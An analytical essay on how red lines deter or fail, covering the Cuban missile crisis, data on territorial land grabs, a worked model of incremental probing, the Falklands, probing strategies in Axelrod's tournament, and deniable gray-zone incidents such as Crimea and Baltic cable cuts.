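In the summer of 1962 Soviet ships were bringing large quantities of arms to Cuba, and Republicans in Congress accused Kennedy of doing nothing about it. On 4 September he stated that there was no evidence of organised Soviet combat forces, Soviet bases or offensive ground-to-ground missiles in Cuba. He warned that if this changed, "the gravest issues would arise", and repeated the warning at a press conference on 13 September.

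Khrushchev had decided in May to send nuclear missiles to Cuba, so Kennedy's line came too late to influence that decision and could only have led him to reverse it. Khrushchev went ahead in secret, and on 11 September his government declared that its arms for Cuba were purely defensive.

For several weeks the Americans could not verify whether the Soviets had crossed the line. Officials feared that Soviet anti-aircraft missiles would shoot down a U-2 spy plane, so they sent none over western Cuba between 5 September and 14 October, when a U-2 photographed the missile sites. Two days later, Kennedy told his advisers that perhaps he should have said the previous month that he didn't care about missiles in Cuba. Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing would increase the danger.

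The line was also arbitrary, according to Theodore Sorensen, who helped write Kennedy's statements. At a conference in 1987, he said he believed Kennedy had drawn it at a point he thought the Soviets had not reached and would not reach. If Washington had known that forty missiles were on their way, Sorensen suggested, it might have announced that it would never tolerate more than a hundred. Sorensen was speaking 25 years later, but his account is hard to reconcile with the view that red lines mark a country's vital interests. Kennedy seems to have expected that no one would test his line, but it still committed him.

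On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval quarantine against ships carrying offensive weapons to Cuba. Soviet ships with missiles on board turned back, but the quarantine did not cover the missiles already on the island, and Soviet crews kept working on them. Khrushchev announced that he would remove them only on 28 October, after Kennedy had threatened further action, promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to take American missiles out of Turkey.

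The two governments then argued about what "offensive" meant. Khrushchev wanted to leave behind his Il-28 light bombers, which were old but could carry nuclear bombs. Kennedy kept the quarantine in place until Khrushchev gave them up on 20 November. The September statement had also warned against organised combat forces. Kennedy got the missiles removed but largely tolerated the Soviet troops. Some 41,000 had reached Cuba, several times as many as American intelligence had estimated. Most eventually left, but less because of American threats than because Khrushchev and Fidel Castro had fallen out.

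Altman's second case study is Cuba. Khrushchev's attempt to present Kennedy with finished missile bases fits Altman's theory, but the removal of the missiles fits it less well. Khrushchev removed missiles already in place because he feared an attack and because Kennedy offered him something in return, which is much closer to the traditional account of coercion.

### What the data on land grabs show

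The crises over Berlin and Cuba are famous because they nearly led to nuclear war, so they may not be typical. To learn what challengers usually do, Altman (2018), in *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, collected data on attempts to take territory from 1918 to 2017. Altman illustrates the categories with a gunman who wants a rich man's wallet. He can shoot the man and take it (brute force), threaten to shoot until the man hands it over (coercion), or grab it and bet that the man won't attack him to get it back (a fait accompli). In the data, Altman coded attempts to conquer a whole state as brute force, transfers of territory under threat as coercion, and attempts to conquer a small part of a state as faits accomplis, or land grabs.

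Faits accomplis are by far the most common of the three in recent decades. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022), a podcast interview with an American army officer, cites Altman's finding of 65 land grabs after 1945 and only four attempts to absorb an entire state by force. Coerced transfers were even rarer. The newest version of the data, in the book *Taking Territory*, covers 175 attempts at conquest between 1918 and 2024, according to *Dan Altman* (Dickey Center, 2026), a notice of the book.

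In his thesis, Altman found that two-thirds of all land grabs since 1918 targeted a geographical gray area, meaning either an ambiguous border or an island awkwardly placed between two countries. He concluded that gray areas make faits accomplis more likely because they make it easier to gain land without provoking a war.

Altman counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, of which only one, Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in 1982, led to war. No third party fired a shot to defend the victim in any of the 36. Seizures on land have been more violent. Pakistan's infiltration of the Kargil district of Kashmir in 1999 led to war with India, and according to the Dickey Center notice, miscalculated faits accomplis have led to many of the wars since 1945.

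These numbers do not measure how well red lines work, because the data leave out lines that nobody dared to cross. The two-thirds figure alone also does not prove that gray areas attract challengers. If two-thirds of all the territory worth grabbing lay in gray areas, challengers who chose at random would produce the same result.

*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman 2020) found that challengers increasingly picked places with few inhabitants and no garrison, where the risk of war was lower. The Falklands, by contrast, had a small garrison and about 1,800 inhabitants. Suppose that seizing an empty island leads to war 3 per cent of the time and seizing a garrisoned one 50 per cent of the time. If challengers only ever seize empty islands, the recorded rate of war will be 3 per cent, about the same as Altman's one in 36. A government that used this figure to judge the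 risk of attacking a garrisoned island would underestimate that risk by a factor of more than fifteen.

Most seizures since 1990 took place where there were no troops, but it isn't clear that garrisons deter seizures. Colas suggests that soldiers may act as a tripwire, or that states may station them in the places they value most and would fight for anyway.

The three categories are not quite comparable, because a land grab counts as soon as a state attempts it, while coercion counts only if the victim hands over the land. Failed threats are therefore left out. "Small" also covers a wide range of seizures. Altman counts Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 as a fait accompli, although Ukraine lost 10,000 square miles and two million citizens, according to Colas. An article in War on the Rocks objects that most of the cases involve small islands, rugged and thinly populated land or covert infiltration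 of mountains. Such cases may be a poor guide to an attack on a city like West Berlin.

Many challengers may have had motives other than exploiting a gap in a red line. *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate* (Altman and Lee, 2022) argues that the material or ethnic value of the land explains few seizures since 1945. States more often take territory to be seen taking it, and the paper traces many attempts to officers who hope to advance their careers. Even a line with no gaps that would deter a rational government may therefore fail to deter an ambitious officer.

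### Clear lines or vague ones

Schelling favoured lines that nobody could mistake. In a passage in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*, he asks how a government could limit itself to "some" nuclear weapons in a war. If it allows ten, why not eleven, or a hundred? Both sides can recognise a limit of none. National boundaries and rivers are also easy to recognise, and the Yalu, between North Korea and Manchuria, was both. Such a line may not be in the best place, but it is hard to cross only slightly.

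Clear lines may also prevent accidents. Beardsley and Wilkenfeld (2025) report some indication that crises are most volatile in their early stages, because often neither side yet understands the other's red lines. Clear lines also make it harder for a challenger to pass off a crossing as a mistake.

The usual argument for vagueness is that a challenger who knows where the line is knows how much he can take. If the woman with the fence had announced her actual threshold, her neighbour would have taken nineteen centimetres a year instead of four. Whether vagueness works in the long run depends on how easily he can find her threshold by probing, which is calculated in the next section.

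In January 1950 the American secretary of state, Dean Acheson, gave a speech describing a defence perimeter in the Pacific that left out South Korea. North Korea invaded in June, and people often cite the speech to show the danger of clarity. But the speech did not give the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, the idea of invading, because he had sought Soviet support for an invasion before American troops left the South in 1949. The speech also misstated the American line. The United States went to war for South Korea within days, so its actual threshold was far lower than the one Acheson had seemed to state. If he had known this and said so, the North might have held back.

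Eisenhower's position on Quemoy is a better case for vagueness, because he could not safely promise either to defend the island or to give it up. Staying vague let him decide later and kept Chiang from relying on him too much. It also gave China a strong reason to test him, which it did twice in four years.

A clear line carries a different risk for the defender, because the adversary can simply ignore it. Altman and Powers (2022) make this point in *When Redlines Fail*, though they do not conclude that governments should abandon red lines. But an unenforced line can expose the defender. Colas notes that Western governments crossed many of Russia's red lines within months of its 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and he infers from Russia's inaction that it lacked the ability or the will to stop them.

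Gould-Davies's *Putin Has No Red Lines* rejects the red-line metaphor because it implies that a state has defined limits to what it will accept. Kennedy's statements on Cuba give this objection some support. He doesn't seem to have had a fixed limit in mind until he announced one, and the announcement then became a reason to enforce it. A defender may therefore end up fighting for a line she drew casually, which is an argument for choosing the line carefully rather than for leaving it vague.

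A defender can be clear about what she forbids and vague about what she will do. Kennedy explicitly named ground-to-ground missiles, but his warning that "the gravest issues would arise" didn't tell Khrushchev how he would respond. The North Atlantic Treaty is similar. It treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, but each member takes "such action as it deems necessary". The challenger then can't claim he misunderstood what was forbidden, and the defender can choose a response that suits the violation. But a challenger may count on her choosing a weak one.

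Even a perfectly clear threat leaves some gaps. Altman calls a clear declaratory policy "no panacea" against faits accomplis, and Altman and Miller show why in a study of red lines against nuclear proliferation. A government can draw its line at enriching uranium, building a weapon or testing one, and each choice leaves a gap that a proliferator can exploit. Outsiders can usually detect a nuclear test, for example, but a country that tests a bomb can already build one. A line at building the weapon comes earlier, but a country can do that work in a workshop no inspector has seen.

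## How probing finds an unknown threshold

A challenger who faces an untested threat can search for its threshold. George and Smoke listed the limited probe as a separate type in their 1974 typology of challenges to deterrence. Jakub Grygiel and A. Wess Mitchell explain why states that want to change the international order would probe. Their article *Predators on the Frontier* (The American Interest, 2016) describes probing as assertive diplomacy combined with "small but bold military actions" that test the outer reaches of American power.

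A December 2013 article in War on the Rocks quotes a 2011 essay that compares probing to testing a hypothesis. America's rivals suspect that it is in decline but do not know how much freedom this gives them. They therefore test the commitments where American strength is spread thinnest, and use the response to judge what else they can change without serious consequences. The article suggests that China was probing in this way when it expanded the zone in the East China Sea where it expects aircraft to identify themselves.

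Probing at the edges carries little risk, because the defender is unlikely to start a war over a minor commitment. But for the same reason, the challenger may learn little about how she would defend something she values more. Grygiel and Mitchell's account also leaves open how far a challenger should go, which depends on what he stands to lose.

### How far to go

The following calculation is an invented illustration. Suppose the neighbour with the garden fence wants a strip of lawn one metre wide. The woman next door will sue once the total width he has taken reaches a threshold, which he thinks is equally likely to lie anywhere from 0 to 1 metre. For him, a lawsuit would be as bad as losing 0.2 metres of lawn, so L = 0.2. It would also reverse the step that provoked it and end his campaign.

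We assume that she sees every movement of the fence, that her threshold never changes, and that she sues as soon as he reaches it. We also assume that he cares only about his average result. Her threshold applies to his total gains. If she judged each movement separately, he would not need to search for her threshold, because he could take the whole metre in steps too small to provoke her.

Suppose first that he moves the fence only once, by s metres. The chance that her threshold is s or less is also s. If it is, he loses 0.2 and gains nothing. Otherwise he keeps s. His average gain is

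s(1 − s) − 0.2s = 0.8s − s².

This is greatest when s is 0.4. He then earns 0.16 on average and has a 40 per cent chance of a lawsuit.

Now suppose that he moves the fence a millimetre at a time, planning to stop at x, and that a lawsuit reverses only the last millimetre. If her threshold is above x, he ends up with x. If it is below x, he keeps almost everything up to the threshold, which is x/2 on average, and loses 0.2. His average gain is

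x(1 − x) + x²/2 − 0.2x = 0.8x − x²/2.

The best stopping point is now 0.8. He earns 0.32, twice as much as before, but the chance of a lawsuit has also doubled, to 80 per cent.

He goes so far because each further millimetre carries little risk. Once he has taken half a metre without being sued, he knows that her threshold lies somewhere in the remaining 500 millimetres. The next millimetre has a 1 in 500 chance of provoking a lawsuit that would cost him the equivalent of 200 millimetres, so its expected cost is 0.4 millimetres and it is worth taking. At 0.9 metres the chance is 1 in 100 and the expected cost is 2 millimetres, which is more than the millimetre he would gain. He should stop at 0.8 metres, where the expected cost equals the gain.

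Suppose instead that the court makes him return everything he has taken (a roll-back). He then ends up with either x or a loss of 0.2, however many steps he took, just as he did when he moved the fence once. Tiny steps therefore earn him 0.16 again, and he should stop at 0.4.

If he knew her threshold, he would stop a millimetre short of it. He would gain 0.5 on average and never face a lawsuit.

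| The neighbour's plan | Stops at | Chance of a lawsuit | His average gain | Land she loses on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.40 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Four equal steps, earlier gains kept | 0.64 | 64% | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Tiny steps, earlier gains kept | 0.80 | 80% | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Tiny steps, all gains rolled back | 0.40 | 40% | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Threshold known | just below it | 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

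A challenger does not need to slice very finely, because four steps earn him 80 per cent of what he could get from an unlimited number. Tiny steps whose gains he keeps earn exactly twice as much as a single step, whatever the lawsuit costs, as long as it costs less than the whole strip is worth. If the lawsuit's cost, L, rises to 0.5, for example, tiny steps earn 0.125 and a single step earns 0.0625.

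The last column helps compare clear and vague lines. If the woman announces her threshold and he believes her, she loses half a metre on average and never has to sue. If she keeps it secret and he can advance in tiny steps and keep what he takes, she loses 0.48 metres, only two centimetres less, and has an 80 per cent chance of going to court. When a lawsuit would take back all his gains, vagueness halves her losses, because he must risk everything he has taken each time he tests her. A defender who wants to benefit from an uncertain threshold therefore needs some way to make probing risky.

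### What a challenger can infer from silence

If the neighbour has taken half a metre without a lawsuit, he has reason to think the woman is more lenient than he first thought. Her threshold must lie between 0.5 and 1 metres, so his estimate of it rises from 0.5 to 0.75. But taking another ten centimetres now carries a 20 per cent chance of a lawsuit, up from 10 per cent for the first ten. A challenger who looks only at his higher estimate will grow bolder as the risk increases.

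Even a small doubt about whether the defender has a threshold can turn a limited search into an attempt to take everything. Suppose he initially sees a one in six chance that she would never sue, and otherwise thinks her threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the metre. By the time he has taken 0.8 metres without being sued, that chance has risen to one in two. If his initial suspicion is even slightly stronger than one in six and he can keep his earlier gains, he should keep going until he has taken the whole metre.

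These inferences depend on her seeing every step and responding as soon as he reaches her threshold. In practice, she may have missed the act, tolerated it or postponed her response.

The less likely she is to notice a move, the less he learns from her silence. Suppose he moves the fence by 0.3 metres in one step, and she has only an even chance of noticing. If nothing happens, he still can't be sure that her threshold is above 0.3. There is an 18 per cent chance that he has already passed it and that she will take him to court once she notices.

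If she noticed that he had moved the fence and did nothing, he has learned something, but perhaps only about how she responded to that act on that day. She may care less about the corner behind the compost heap than about her rose bed. She may also have given way to see whether he would stop. Her silence is more dangerous for him if she has only put off responding, because she may be collecting photographs and talking to a lawyer while he plans the next step. When the summons arrives, he may think she is suing because of the last time he moved the fence, although she decided to sue over an earlier time.

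### Southern Thule and the Falklands

Britain and Argentina both claimed the Falkland Islands in the South Atlantic and their dependencies, which included South Georgia and the South Sandwich Islands. In February 1976 an Argentine destroyer fired on a British research ship near the Falklands. The British foreign secretary, James Callaghan, told his minister of state, Ted Rowlands, to make clear to Argentina that Britain "would defend the Islands" against force. It was less clear how Britain would respond to a move against an uninhabited dependency.

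Later that year Argentina put military personnel on Southern Thule, in the South Sandwich Islands, more than 1,000 miles from the Falklands. According to the *Falkland Islands Review* (1983), a Committee of Privy Counsellors' official inquiry into Britain's conduct before the 1982 war, the Argentines probably landed in November 1976, and a helicopter from the British patrol ship HMS Endurance found them on 20 December. Britain was silent for the first month because it did not know they were there.

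When Britain asked about the base, Argentina called it a scientific station, and an official hinted that it would not be permanent. Rowlands told Parliament that Argentines had done scientific work on the island in the 1950s (Hansard, 1978), which gave the explanation some basis. But British intelligence thought that Argentina wanted to demonstrate its sovereignty, gain a bargaining counter for coming talks and probe Britain's reaction.

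Argentina had prepared for a stronger response. According to intelligence that reached London in January 1977, Argentina had planned to announce the base in mid or late March, too late for British ships to enter South Atlantic waters. If Britain had captured the men on Southern Thule, Argentina would have removed a British scientific party from South Georgia in reprisal. But Britain only made a formal protest, and it kept the matter from its own public until May 1978. In February 1978 David Owen, the foreign secretary, told his Argentine counterpart that Britain wanted the base to remain secret, according to History News Network's *National Archives*.

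Argentina had overestimated how strictly Britain would defend Southern Thule, and learned this by landing there. In January 1977, British intelligence warned that Britain's response might encourage Argentina to take further military action. Britain then offered a scientific agreement that would have legitimised the station. Elected councillors from the Falklands would accept the agreement only if it covered Southern Thule alone, because they feared that another Argentine foothold would start a process that ended with the loss of the Falklands themselves.

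Britain was willing to do more than its quiet protest suggested. When tension rose again in late 1977, ministers sent a nuclear-powered submarine to the Falklands and two frigates to wait about a thousand miles away. They wanted a force that could resist limited acts of aggression if the coming talks went badly. But they kept the deployment secret, and the Committee of Privy Counsellors found no evidence that Argentina ever learned of it. The force therefore could not change the impression Argentina had formed from Southern Thule, or deter an attack that Argentina might have been considering.

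Argentina invaded the Falklands on 2 April 1982. Britain sent a fleet and retook them in June, after a war that killed about 900 people. Hansard (1983) records that Britain repossessed Southern Thule on 20 June. An Argentine officer who had concluded in 1977 that Britain would tolerate the base there would have been right for more than five years.

Admiral Jorge Anaya, a member of the junta that ordered the 1982 invasion, had seen something of British policy at first hand as naval attaché in London in the autumn of 1977, but this does not show that the probe at Southern Thule influenced his decision. By 1982 both countries had new leaders, and years of talks about sovereignty had produced no settlement. Even at the time of the probe, Argentina was considering more than Britain's response to it. British intelligence reported that the Argentine navy shelved an earlier invasion plan in February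 1977 because it could not count on support from the Third World or the communist countries.

If the junta did rely on Southern Thule, it relied on the wrong test. Britain had tolerated a base on a barren island where no British subject lived, whereas the Falklands had a settled population and a garrison. In 1976 the British chiefs of staff had privately described retaking the Falklands as a major operation at very long range, but "far from impossible". The landing on Southern Thule gave Argentina no information about whether Britain was willing or able to mount such an operation.

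### Two probing programs in Axelrod's tournament

We can see exactly how each defender would respond in a computer tournament, unlike in the Falklands dispute. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran two tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as the yearly game described earlier (3 each if both players cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player). *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod 1980) reports on the second tournament, which had 62 entrants. Anatol Rapoport's program TIT FOR TAT, which cooperates on the first move and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both tournaments.

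Two of the other entries in the second tournament were designed to find opponents they could exploit. *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second*, from the open-source Axelrod-Python library, gives their rules. David Gladstein's TESTER defects on the first move. If the opponent ever defects, TESTER "apologises" by cooperating once and then plays TIT FOR TAT for the rest of the game. Otherwise it cooperates on the second and third moves and then alternates between defection and cooperation.

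TESTER's ideal target was TIT FOR TWO TATS, an entry by the biologist John Maynard Smith. Axelrod-Python's *Overview of past Tournaments* describes it as a version of TIT FOR TAT that retaliates only after two defections. TESTER never defects twice in a row against an opponent that has not retaliated, so TIT FOR TWO TATS never retaliates, and TESTER can keep alternating between cooperation and defection until the game ends.

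TESTER's scores against other entries follow from their rules. GRUDGER, by James Friedman, is the trigger strategy from the yearly game. A program by William Adams cooperates at first but counts its opponent's defections, ignoring one on the first move. It starts to punish when the count reaches four. The table gives the scores for a game of 151 moves, the average length in the tournament. Two players who always cooperate would earn 453 each.

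| Opponent | TESTER's score | Opponent's score | TESTER's gain over 453 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIT FOR TWO TATS | 603 | 228 | +150 |
| Adams's program | 457 | 437 | +4 |
| TIT FOR TAT | 452 | 452 | −1 |
| GRUDGER | 153 | 158 | −300 |

Against TIT FOR TAT, TESTER scores one point less than it would from mutual cooperation, because it gains 5 on the first move, accepts 0 on the second as an apology, and then cooperates. It loses far more against GRUDGER, because the apology has no effect. TESTER needs two victims like TIT FOR TWO TATS to make up for one GRUDGER.

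Adams's program resembles the defender in the fence calculation who keeps a running account but does not roll back earlier gains. TESTER defects five times before the punishment begins, then loses most but not all of what it gained. Adams's program ends up 16 points worse off than if both had cooperated throughout. It still came fifth in the tournament, so this degree of tolerance did it little harm against the field.

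Craig Feathers's TRANQUILIZER waits longer before defecting. According to Axelrod, it tends to cooperate with a cooperative opponent for the first dozen or two moves, then defects once. If the opponent keeps cooperating, the defections become more frequent. As long as it earns an average of at least 2.25 points a move, it never defects twice in a row or more than a quarter of the time.

In the reconstructed code, TRANQUILIZER records what it earns when it defects and on the next move, when it always cooperates. Its starting estimate is 5 points followed by 0, the result of a defection that the opponent punishes at once, which gives it about a 5 per cent chance of defecting on a move. If the opponent lets the first defection pass, TRANQUILIZER earns 3 on the next move instead of 0, and the chance rises to 15 per cent. The chance is 21 per cent after four unpunished defections, and it can approach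 but not exceed 25 per cent. TIT FOR TAT punishes every defection, so the estimate does not rise.

TRANQUILIZER can also exploit TIT FOR TWO TATS easily, because TRANQUILIZER never defects twice in a row. At its upper limit of one defection in four moves, TRANQUILIZER would average 3.5 points a move and TIT FOR TWO TATS 2.25. TESTER does better against the same opponent, averaging about 4 points a move to its opponent's 1.5. But TESTER has to risk a defection before it has any information about its opponent, whereas TRANQUILIZER first benefits from a period of cooperation.

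Neither program did well overall, with TRANQUILIZER finishing 27th and TESTER 46th. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) ran the surviving code 25,000 times and found TESTER in 36th place, so its original rank may be partly due to chance. TIT FOR TAT won 63 per cent of the reruns.

The field was unfavourable to probing because entrants knew how well TIT FOR TAT had done in the first tournament, and many, as Knight and colleagues point out, designed programs to resemble it or to cooperate with it. A program that probes needs to meet enough opponents it can exploit to make up for the points it loses by provoking others. Later evidence is mixed. In a tournament of 19 strategies that Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012, four programs that open with test defections came 5th, 9th, 15th and 17th by average score,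 according to Axelrod-Python. TIT FOR TWO TATS came third, so tolerating single defections need not hurt a program's score when few opponents exploit it.

Even so, TESTER and TRANQUILIZER affected how other programs fared. Axelrod could predict almost all the variation in the programs' overall scores from their results against just five entries, including these two. The rerun confirmed that results against the five predict overall scores well, although TESTER added the least. An easily exploited program could therefore lose ground even though the programs that exploited it finished in the middle of the table or lower.

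These opponents were also easier to test than a government. Each followed a fixed rule, detected every defection and began every game with no memory of earlier ones. When Knight and colleagues reran the tournament with a 1 per cent chance that any move would be reversed by accident, TIT FOR TAT lost its lead, and programs that cooperated less than their opponents tended to do better, possibly because accidents make retaliation more damaging. A single accidental defection can set two copies of TIT FOR TAT retaliating in turn for many moves. To avoid this, a defender has to forgive some defections, which lets a challenger pass off deliberate defections as accidents.

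## How deniable violations work in the gray zone

When Knight and colleagues added accidents to Axelrod's tournament, the programs had accurate information about whether an opponent had defected, but not about whether the defection was an accident. Governments often have less information, and a challenger can exploit a defender's uncertainty about whether a violation happened, who committed it and whether it was deliberate.

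Suppose the woman with the garden fence comes home from a holiday and thinks the fence is closer to her roses than it was. Nobody has ever surveyed the boundary, so she isn't sure the fence has moved. If she finds an old photograph that proves it has, her neighbour can blame the workmen who were mending the lane. If a passer-by saw him digging, he can say he was replacing a rotten post and misjudged the position. He doesn't need to choose a story in advance, because he can switch to the next one as evidence comes in, and each gains him time.

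Suppose a landowner is 80 per cent sure that her fence has moved, 80 per cent sure that, if it moved, her neighbour moved it, and 80 per cent sure that, if he moved it, he meant to. Multiplying these probabilities makes her only 51 per cent sure that he deliberately took her land.

How sure she needs to be depends on what is at stake. Let B be what she gains by punishing a guilty neighbour, M the harm she suffers by punishing an innocent one, and P the probability that he is guilty. She should act when PB > (1 − P)M, which means when

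P > M/(B + M).

If M is 40, she needs to be 80 per cent sure to act on a small violation for which B is 10, but only 20 per cent sure to act on a large one for which B is 160. At 51 per cent she would punish the large violation and let the small one pass. A challenger who keeps his violations small therefore needs to create only a little doubt.

A challenger's denial can help him even if the defender doesn't believe it. She may need the support of people who do, or she may welcome an excuse to avoid a fight.

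### What a count of incidents can show

Many incidents together can be strong evidence of deliberate violations, even when each one alone is weak evidence. Suppose accidents damage a defender's cables in 5 per cent of weeks, and a challenger who sometimes cuts them on purpose raises the rate to 10 per cent. The table compares the two cases. Its last column shows the gap between them divided by the standard deviation (the typical size of chance variation) when there are only accidents.

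| Weeks observed | Incidents expected from accidents alone | Incidents expected with a challenger | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 2.3 |
| 400 | 20 | 40 | 4.6 |

After 20 weeks the defender can conclude almost nothing. Accidents alone would produce two or more incidents 26 per cent of the time, and with an active challenger there would still be a 39 per cent chance of one or none. After 400 weeks, the likely ranges of incident counts with and without a challenger barely overlap. If the defender initially thought a challenger as likely as not, two incidents in 20 weeks would raise her estimate to 60 per cent. Forty incidents in 400 weeks, the same rate, would make the odds about 3,900 to 1 in favour of a challenger.

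Even then she could not say which incidents were deliberate. About half of the 40 would be accidents, so if she accused the challenger of any one of them, she would have an even chance of being wrong. She could therefore justify a response to the total but not to any single incident. She would also have waited nearly eight years, during which the challenger would have cut about 20 cables.

The calculation assumes that she knows the accident rate and that it stays the same. If older ships and worse crews had doubled the rate, she would see the same 40 incidents without any challenger. The count would also rise if people began to report damage they used to ignore. The calculation also assumes that the incidents are independent, but one storm can break several cables.

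### Whether it happened: chemical weapons in Syria

On 20 August 2012 President Obama said the United States would consider it a red line if "a whole bunch of chemical weapons" began moving around or being used in Syria's civil war, but he did not say how he would respond to a small number.

Reports of small attacks followed. On 19 March 2013 people died at Khan al-Assal, near Aleppo, and the government and the rebels each accused the other of using a chemical weapon. The fighting kept most outside investigators away, and samples passed through many hands before reaching foreign laboratories. On 25 April the White House told Congress that American intelligence agencies believed "with varying degrees of confidence" that the Syrian government had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. The White House said it needed corroborated facts before acting.

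On 13 June, 86 days after the attack at Khan al-Assal, the White House announced that it now had high confidence that chemical weapons had been used. It estimated that chemical attacks had killed 100 to 150 people and promised military support to the rebels. A United Nations mission did not report until December that it had credible information corroborating the use of chemical weapons at Khan al-Assal.

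On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with sarin hit Ghouta, a group of Damascus suburbs. They killed hundreds of people; the US government counted 1,429 dead. The Syrian government denied responsibility, and Russia blamed the rebels. This time the United States publicly blamed the Syrian government within nine days. UN inspectors, who had just arrived in Damascus to investigate the earlier reports, confirmed the use of sarin on 16 September, but their mandate didn't allow them to say who used it. A large attack is harder to deny because it leaves more rocket fragments and patients to examine.

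The British parliament voted against military action on 29 August, and Obama asked Congress to authorise it. Before Congress voted, Russia and the United States agreed that Syria would give up its chemical weapons, and Syria handed over about 1,300 tonnes. The American threat had failed to deter the attack but helped to compel the disarmament. The disarmament was incomplete, and a joint investigation by the UN and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons found that the Syrian government used sarin again in April 2017, at Khan Shaykhun.

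The small attacks may have been probes, and the weak response to them may have led to Ghouta, but a commander might also have used a small amount of sarin to take a particular street. It is also uncertain who in the Syrian government ordered the Ghouta attack. In September 2013 the German newspaper Bild reported, citing German intelligence, that commanders had repeatedly asked the presidential palace for permission to use chemical weapons and that the palace had refused. If the report is accurate, President Assad may not have been testing Obama.

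### Who did it: Crimea

Russia could not hide its seizure of Crimea in 2014 or plausibly call it an accident, so it denied that its soldiers were responsible. Early on 27 February, days after Ukraine's president fled the capital, armed men without insignia took over the regional parliament in Simferopol. Others occupied airports and surrounded Ukrainian bases. Russia already had a naval base at Sevastopol, and its agreement with Ukraine allowed it up to 25,000 troops there, so the presence of Russian soldiers on the peninsula did not prove that Russia was behind the takeover.

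On 4 March President Putin said that the men were local self-defence forces and that anyone could buy such uniforms in a shop. The US State Department contradicted him the next day, pointing out that the men drove vehicles with Russian military number plates and told journalists who they were. Attribution had taken less than a week, but by then the operation was nearly over. Russia signed a treaty annexing Crimea on 18 March, 19 days after the first seizure, and on 17 April Putin acknowledged that Russian servicemen had taken part. Not until January 2021 did the European Court of Human Rights find that Russia had had effective control of Crimea since 27 February 2014.

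Ukraine did not fight for Crimea. The United States and the European Union began sanctioning Russian and Crimean officials on 17 March, and the other G8 members suspended Russia, but these measures did not reverse the annexation.

*Salami Tactics* treats plausible deniability as a way to calm the defender's fear of further losses. In Crimea the denial was not very plausible, and it is hard to tell how much it contributed to Ukraine's restraint. It may have made Ukrainian soldiers hesitate to fire because they could not be certain whom they were shooting at. But Ukraine had other reasons to hold back. According to minutes Ukraine published in 2016, its acting defence minister told the country's security council on 28 February 2014 that he could gather only about 5,000 troops fit for combat. With so few troops, the government might have held back even if the men had worn Russian insignia.

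Putin could drop the denial once the annexation was complete, but Russia kept up a similar denial for years in the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine. An opinion article from the Center for European Policy Analysis argues that Russia used long negotiations over the region to disguise its involvement while the rebels it supported consolidated their control. Such a denial is useful for as long as the challenger wants to take part in talks as a mediator rather than as a party to the war.

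### Whether it was meant: drones and cables around NATO

On the night of 9 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones entered Polish airspace during an attack on Ukraine. NATO aircraft shot down several of them. Russia said it had not planned to hit any targets in Poland, and its ally Belarus said that jamming had sent some drones off course. President Trump said it could have been a mistake, and the Polish prime minister, Donald Tusk, replied that it was not. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, and within three days NATO announced a new operation to guard its eastern flank.

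Poland's best argument that the incursion was deliberate was the number of drones, since one stray is easier to explain as an accident than 20 in one night. The number makes an accident less likely but doesn't rule it out, because the same jamming can divert a whole group.

Other incidents that month left more basic doubts about whether a violation had occurred or who was responsible. On 19 September Estonia said three Russian fighters had spent 12 minutes in its airspace, while Russia insisted they had stayed in neutral airspace. Three days later, drone sightings closed Copenhagen airport for about four hours. The Danish prime minister said she could not rule out Russian involvement, which Russia denied. The police shot nothing down and named no culprit in the days that followed.

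Attribution can fail even when a severed cable proves that something happened and tracking data show which ships passed over it. A cable between Latvia and Lithuania broke on 2 January 2026, and four ships had crossed it that day on their way to the port of Liepaja, according to gCaptain's *Latvia Finds No Link Between Ship and Baltic Cable Breach* (2026). Police inspected one ship's anchor and logs and found nothing to connect it with the damage.

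Investigators quickly identified the ship in most of the well-known Baltic cases, and the dispute has been over whether the damage was intentional. On 25 December 2024 the Eagle S, a Cook Islands-flagged tanker carrying Russian oil, damaged five cables off Finland with its anchor. Finnish forces boarded it soon afterwards. The European Union's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, said within days that such incidents were part of a deliberate and coordinated pattern, while a Finnish investigator called intent "a completely essential issue" still to be clarified, as ABC News' *Finnish investigators find anchor drag mark on the Baltic seabed* reported.

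American and European officials soon leaned toward accident as the explanation. In January 2025 they told the Washington Post that intercepted communications and other evidence pointed to inexperienced crews on badly maintained ships. Swedish investigators reached a similar conclusion about the Vezhen, a cargo ship that broke a cable off Gotland that month. They released the ship after a week and blamed the weather, the equipment and poor seamanship.

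Two months later, officials said that cable faults had not risen out of proportion to the growth in shipping, according to The Record's *European officials increasingly certain Baltic Sea cable breaks are accidental, not sabotage*. This is the right comparison, but the officials did not release the figures. Anchor-dragging accidents are also common. The International Cable Protection Committee, an industry body, attributes about 30 per cent of cable damage each year to dragged anchors. It cites a ship that dragged its anchor for some 180 miles in 2008 and damaged six cables.

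Critics doubted that a crew could fail to notice a dragging anchor. A German naval captain argued that the anchor and chain of a ship like the Eagle S weigh over 100 tonnes and make a lot of noise on the seabed. One official answered that some captains know the anchor is down but would rather not argue with their crew about going out to the bow in bad weather.

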